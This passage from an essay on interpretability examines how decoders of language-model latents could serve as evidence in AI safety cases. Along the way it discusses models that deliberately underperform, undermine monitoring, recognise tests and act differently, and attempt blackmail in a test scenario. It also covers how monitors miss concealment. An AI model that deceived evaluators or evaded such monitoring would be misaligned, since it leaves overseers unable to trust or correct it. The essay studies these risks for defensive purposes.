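Some content may also seem to be missing because the lens can't detect it. Each direction in the basic lens corresponds to a single token, so the lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, which could mean that the model calculates with them outside the J-space or that its number representations don't line up with the tokens for them. It is still unknown whether latents also contain ideas that no sentence could express, but they can hold exact quantities, such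 as the relative weights of a dozen candidate answers, that a short description can only approximate.

NLAs can describe content outside the J-space, but their training doesn't favour the J-space itself, which is the part that matters for reasoning. An NLA with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so an NLA could in principle miss it entirely and still reach that score.

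### Why wrong answers are harder to decode

The arithmetic and competition results both suggest that decoding fails most often when the model is wrong, which is when an auditor would most want an explanation. Part of the difference in decoding between right and wrong answers comes from how the researchers measured success.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backward search starts from the correct answer. That answer is present by definition when the model is right, but it is among the top ten candidates only 47% to 56% of the time when the model is wrong, so the search can't succeed in the remaining cases. It still found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. Their other method tests only calculations that give the number in the latent. If a model multiplied 6 by 7 and got 43, the method would never test 6 × 7 and would have to find another way to make 43.

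Some errors could be read from the latents. In one problem, Bailey receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the model has to work out how much she had at first. Coconut answered 140 instead of 60. Its latents contained 40 and then 140, so it had evidently added the allowance to the total instead of subtracting it. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, the correct intermediate values were strongly present even when the final answer was wrong, which suggests that those errors came after the decoded steps.

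Guessing probably explains many of the other failures, since a model that guesses has no steps to decode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly suspect that their models skip steps on the problems they get wrong. The competition results also fit a decoder that invents solutions, because a path to a right answer is easier to invent than a path to a wrong one. Wrong answers are less predictable, but that doesn't seem to be why their descriptions contain coherent reasoning less often. Even among descriptions that singled out Gemma's answer, 27% contained reasonably coherent reasoning when the answer was right, compared with 1 in 26 when it was wrong.

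To test whether a decoder is reading a model's latent representation or solving the problem itself, researchers could train the model to follow a known but faulty procedure. The decoder should describe the faulty step if it is reading the latent, and the correct step if it is solving the problem itself.

Until then, a failed decoding may be most useful as a warning that an answer is unreliable. When an NLA's description singled out Gemma's answer, that answer was right 54% of the time, compared with 15% overall. But this is a warning of incompetence, and a model that deliberately deceives its users may get every step right. Its reasoning could then look as orderly as the reasoning behind a correct sum, or be so well practised that it never enters the J-space.

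## What a safety case can take from a decoder

A decoder can show that an answer is unreliable or help an auditor find faulty training data. Whether these findings help justify using a system depends on what its developer claims about it. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out these claims in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

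### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the taxiing controller, the claim might be that the aircraft will stay on the runway in clear weather, and the verification results would be part of the evidence. The argument would be that the proof covers every image the generator can produce, and that the generator can produce every view the camera will have. The second statement has much weaker support than the first, and a reviewer can see this because the developer had to write both down.

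*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes safety cases from the safety frameworks that developers write for their whole organisation. A framework sets general conditions for developing and deploying AI systems, and a safety case can be used to check whether a specific system meets them.

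A safety case for a large system needs many smaller claims. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests dividing the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent and a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer argues first that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting. A flow chart in goal structuring notation shows how the claims connect.

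A decoder could appear at several places in such a chart. If the claim is that a monitor will catch sabotage, the developer mainly needs the decoder's error rates. If the claim is that the agent doesn't intend sabotage, the decoder's readings have to be true and leave out nothing important, which is far harder to establish. Yet developers may need decoders most for this second kind of claim. Anthropic's *safety cases*, a set of hypothetical sketches, describes a model whose developers can't rule out that it deliberately underperforms on capability tests or undermines monitoring. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence about such a model.

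### Five claims of increasing strength

The claims that a decoder might support range from modest to very ambitious. Take a model that may suspect it is being tested:

1. The information is present. The suspicion can be decoded from the latent.
2. The model uses it. The suspicion affects what the model does.
3. The description is true in detail. The model suspects this particular test, for the reasons the decoder gives.
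4. Nothing dangerous is missing. The model isn't also planning to behave differently after the test.
5. Behaviour will stay within bounds in deployment.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) illustrates what the last claim requires. The developer would have to show that training has nearly reached an equilibrium of the debate game, and that a system at this equilibrium makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. The error rate must then stay within a limit during deployment, and the system must be unable to cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. A decoder that reads one transcript correctly establishes none of these conditions, though it could reveal mistakes that count against them.

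The table gives the strongest claim that the evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Strongest claim supported | Check behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Board in the Othello network | 2: used | Editing the decoded board changed the predicted moves to match |
| Photographs rebuilt from a classifier's latents | 1: present | Comparison with the original photographs |
| Taxiing controller | 5: within bounds, for images the generator can draw | Formal proof about the generator and controller together |
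| Robot safety filters | 5: within an average error rate, in conditions like the calibration runs | Calibration and trials with known hazards |
| Activation oracles | 1: present | Recovery of secret words that were not in the prompt |
| NLAs | 2: used, for a few concepts | Edited descriptions produced vectors that changed behaviour |
| Planted objectives and secret words | 1: present | Comparison with an answer the researchers already knew |
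| Audits of Claude | 1: present, in the best cases | Discovery of the faulty training examples that the descriptions had suggested |
| Latent reasoning on short sums | 3: true in detail | Changing the question changed the decoded numbers as predicted |

The taxiing controller and the robots come closest to supporting a safety case because engineers could define failure in advance, as leaving the runway or spilling the sweets. But the aircraft proof didn't involve reading latents, and the robots' average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard, as happened in the maze.

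No decoder of a language model supports any claim beyond the third, and the third is supported only for arithmetic, because researchers can work out what each step should be. Evidence for one claim also doesn't necessarily support the next. A description can be true even if the model doesn't use what it describes. For example, Claude's latents contained "Spanish", but the model kept writing Spanish without it. This may be why decoders in the CHIVE experiments did not help agents predict the effects of editing a prompt, which depend on what the model uses.

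### Which experiment supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort questions about a model's internals using the causal ladder, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether two things occur together. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns whether changing the first would have changed the second in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the rung above.

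The blackmail test can illustrate all three. Suppose an NLA's output mentions suspicion more often in transcripts where the model declines to blackmail the engineer. This association could arise because the more artificial versions of the scenario produce both the suspicion and the refusal. To test whether suspicion causes refusals, researchers could subtract a vector for suspicion from the model's activations over many runs and count the blackmail attempts. They would also need unrelated vectors as a control, as in the Opus 4.8 audit.

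This intervention gives an average effect over the prompts tested. The counterfactual question concerns a single transcript in which the model declined. In Joshi and colleagues' notation, the researchers have observed a prompt $x_0$, a latent $h_0$ and an output $y_0$, and want to know the output

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$$

that the same prompt would have produced if the latent had been $\tilde h$. A doctor can never observe this for a patient, who has either taken the drug or not. A network can run again on the same prompt with the same random choices, so the experiment is possible in principle. The difficulty is finding an $\tilde h$ that removes the suspicion and leaves everything else alone. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Even a successful edit would settle the matter only for that one run.

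Showing that information is present requires an association, measured against a control such as random labels or a run without activations, while showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. The evidence needed to show that a decoder's sentence is true depends on the sentence. "The text concerns Korean records" can be checked against the text. "The model declined because it suspected a test" is a counterfactual claim, as are many of the sentences an auditor most wants to read.

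Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features have a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers want a label to name the concept the feature stands for, but the usual evidence shows only that the label predicts when the feature is active on new text. They compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

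Even a well-supported reading may not show which way a model's behaviour will shift. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming", or thinking about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though an auditor who had only counted such thoughts would probably have predicted the opposite. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's behaviour depends partly on what it thinks the test is for.

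For deployment, an effect measured on one set of prompts also has to hold on others, which causal researchers call transportability. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed. This is close to Zou's argument that a system can predict well while leaving out the conditions on which its safety depends.

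### Finding something and ruling it out

The fourth claim, that nothing dangerous is missing, is not on the ladder. It concerns what the decoder did not report, so it depends on how often the decoder reports a danger when one is present.

As an illustration, suppose that a sign of concealment is present at 1% of a transcript's tokens, and that the decoder reports it half the time. A randomly chosen token then has a 0.5% chance of revealing it. If an auditor samples 50 tokens, as Anthropic did, the chance of at least one report is

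$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^{50} \approx 22\%$$

The auditor would miss the sign in nearly four out of five such transcripts. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need to read about 600 tokens, assuming the decoder's misses are independent. If the decoder always misses this kind of sign, reading more tokens won't help.

One can turn this into a limit on what a clean audit establishes. Suppose the auditor reads $N$ transcripts and finds nothing, and let $s$ be the probability that the procedure detects a bad transcript. With 95% confidence, the share of bad transcripts is then below roughly

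$$\frac{3}{N s}$$

For 1,000 transcripts and a perfect procedure, the limit is 0.3%. With the 22% detection rate above, it rises to about 1.4%, so a deployment with a million transcripts could contain almost 14,000 bad ones. We can't report a limit without knowing $s$, and for most published audits with NLAs we don't know it, because nobody has measured how often the procedure detects a real hidden intention.

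False alarms cause a separate problem when bad transcripts are rare. In a second illustration, 10 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. The decoder catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 6 | 4 |
| Harmless transcripts | about 400 | about 9,590 |

Only about 1.5% of the flags are right, but a flag is still a fairly good reason to examine a transcript. It multiplies the odds that the transcript is bad by 0.60/0.04 = 15, raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 68. The absence of a flag is a poor reason to stop examining a transcript, because it multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.96, or about 0.42, which lowers the probability only to about 1 in 2,400.

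An auditor can also follow the decoder with a slower check. If that check kept 90% of the bad transcripts and only 2% of the harmless ones, about 5 bad and 8 harmless transcripts would remain, so 40% of the remaining flags would be correct. The four bad transcripts that the decoder missed would never reach the second check, so a first screen should miss as few bad transcripts as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.

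### What developers and standards accept

OpenAI already uses readings of activations as a first screen. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its activation classifiers inspect every token that a monitored model produces and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

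The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, much less than running an NLA on every token would add. The classifiers provide no explanation of what they detect, but the investigators have other evidence to work with.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They recommend live monitoring that misses few misaligned actions, automatic pauses after serious alerts, and tamper-proof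 records of what agents did. They also recommend that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress.

Decoders could help track test awareness, but OpenAI's main evidence on alignment comes from behaviour. *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence, none of which requires a decoder: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI plans to make the agents' search a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

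Interpretability has a more explicit role in OpenAI's work with outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's announcement that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will test claims more like those in a safety case, including that reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. A decoder could provide evidence about this claim, but only if its detection rate is known.

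In earlier work on safety cases, UK AISI similarly distinguished between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment. For detection, developers would need evidence that the readings are accurate, for example from a red team (people who try to defeat the method). Tests with planted secrets provide a simple form of this evidence.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also accepts evidence that explains a model's behaviour, which it calls "mechanistic". It lists six core references for this evidence, compared with at least 26 for evidence from testing and similar observations of behaviour. Safety cases are still new across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says only that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring documentation inspired by them.

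Makers of autonomous vehicles have more established standards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around a safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends earlier standards for road vehicles to AI components and covers assurance arguments. Under either standard, a decoder's output would probably be supporting evidence for a particular claim, such as that a perception network still registers pedestrians at dusk. The developer would still have to show how the whole vehicle performs in those conditions.

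### One layer among several, or false confidence

The usual argument for using imperfect decoders is that no safeguard has to work alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or raise an alert. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on isolating and monitoring the model. A decoder that catches some problems could be worth adding at that stage even if it misses many others.

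How much a decoder adds to behavioural tests depends on whether both miss the same models. Suppose the tests miss 20% of dangerous models and the decoder misses 60%. If their misses are independent, 12% of dangerous models get past both. If the decoder misses every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20%, and a safety case that multiplied the two rates would understate it by eight percentage points.

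Supporters can reasonably expect decoders and behavioural tests to fail for different reasons, since a model that controls its words may not control its activations. But both may miss the same models. A model is most likely to pass a test it should fail if it recognises the test, and Anthropic's NLA failed to report such recognition even at tokens right beside the model's own written remarks about it. An NLA may also share blind spots with the model it was copied from.

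Critics therefore worry that unvalidated readings are worse than none. Fluent descriptions of a harmless train of thought could persuade a review board to approve a model it would otherwise hold back, or lead a team to cut other tests. Mowshowitz raises a broader objection in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He considers OpenAI's September guidelines a good list and far better than current practice, but doubts that completing every item would make a sufficient safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Adding a decoder to the list would answer this objection only if it supported a claim that the other items leave open.

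Validating a decoder would resolve much of the doubt about its readings but is difficult to do well. Researchers can measure how often it detects secrets planted in models, but the narrow training used to plant them often leaves unusually clear traces, so the measured rate may overstate how often the decoder would detect flaws that arise naturally. The rate may also change with further training. OpenAI's guidelines keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. Training a model against its decoder may likewise make the decoder's readings uninformative.

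The critics' argument is much stronger against reassuring readings than against worrying ones. Safety engineers call any reason to doubt a safety case a "defeater". A decoded phrase such as "cleanup to avoid detection" can serve as a defeater even if the decoder is often wrong, because investigators can examine the code and find out what the model did. A false alarm mostly wastes their time. A developer who cites the absence of such phrases as evidence of safety has to state how often the decoder would have produced one for this kind of model and this kind of concealment.
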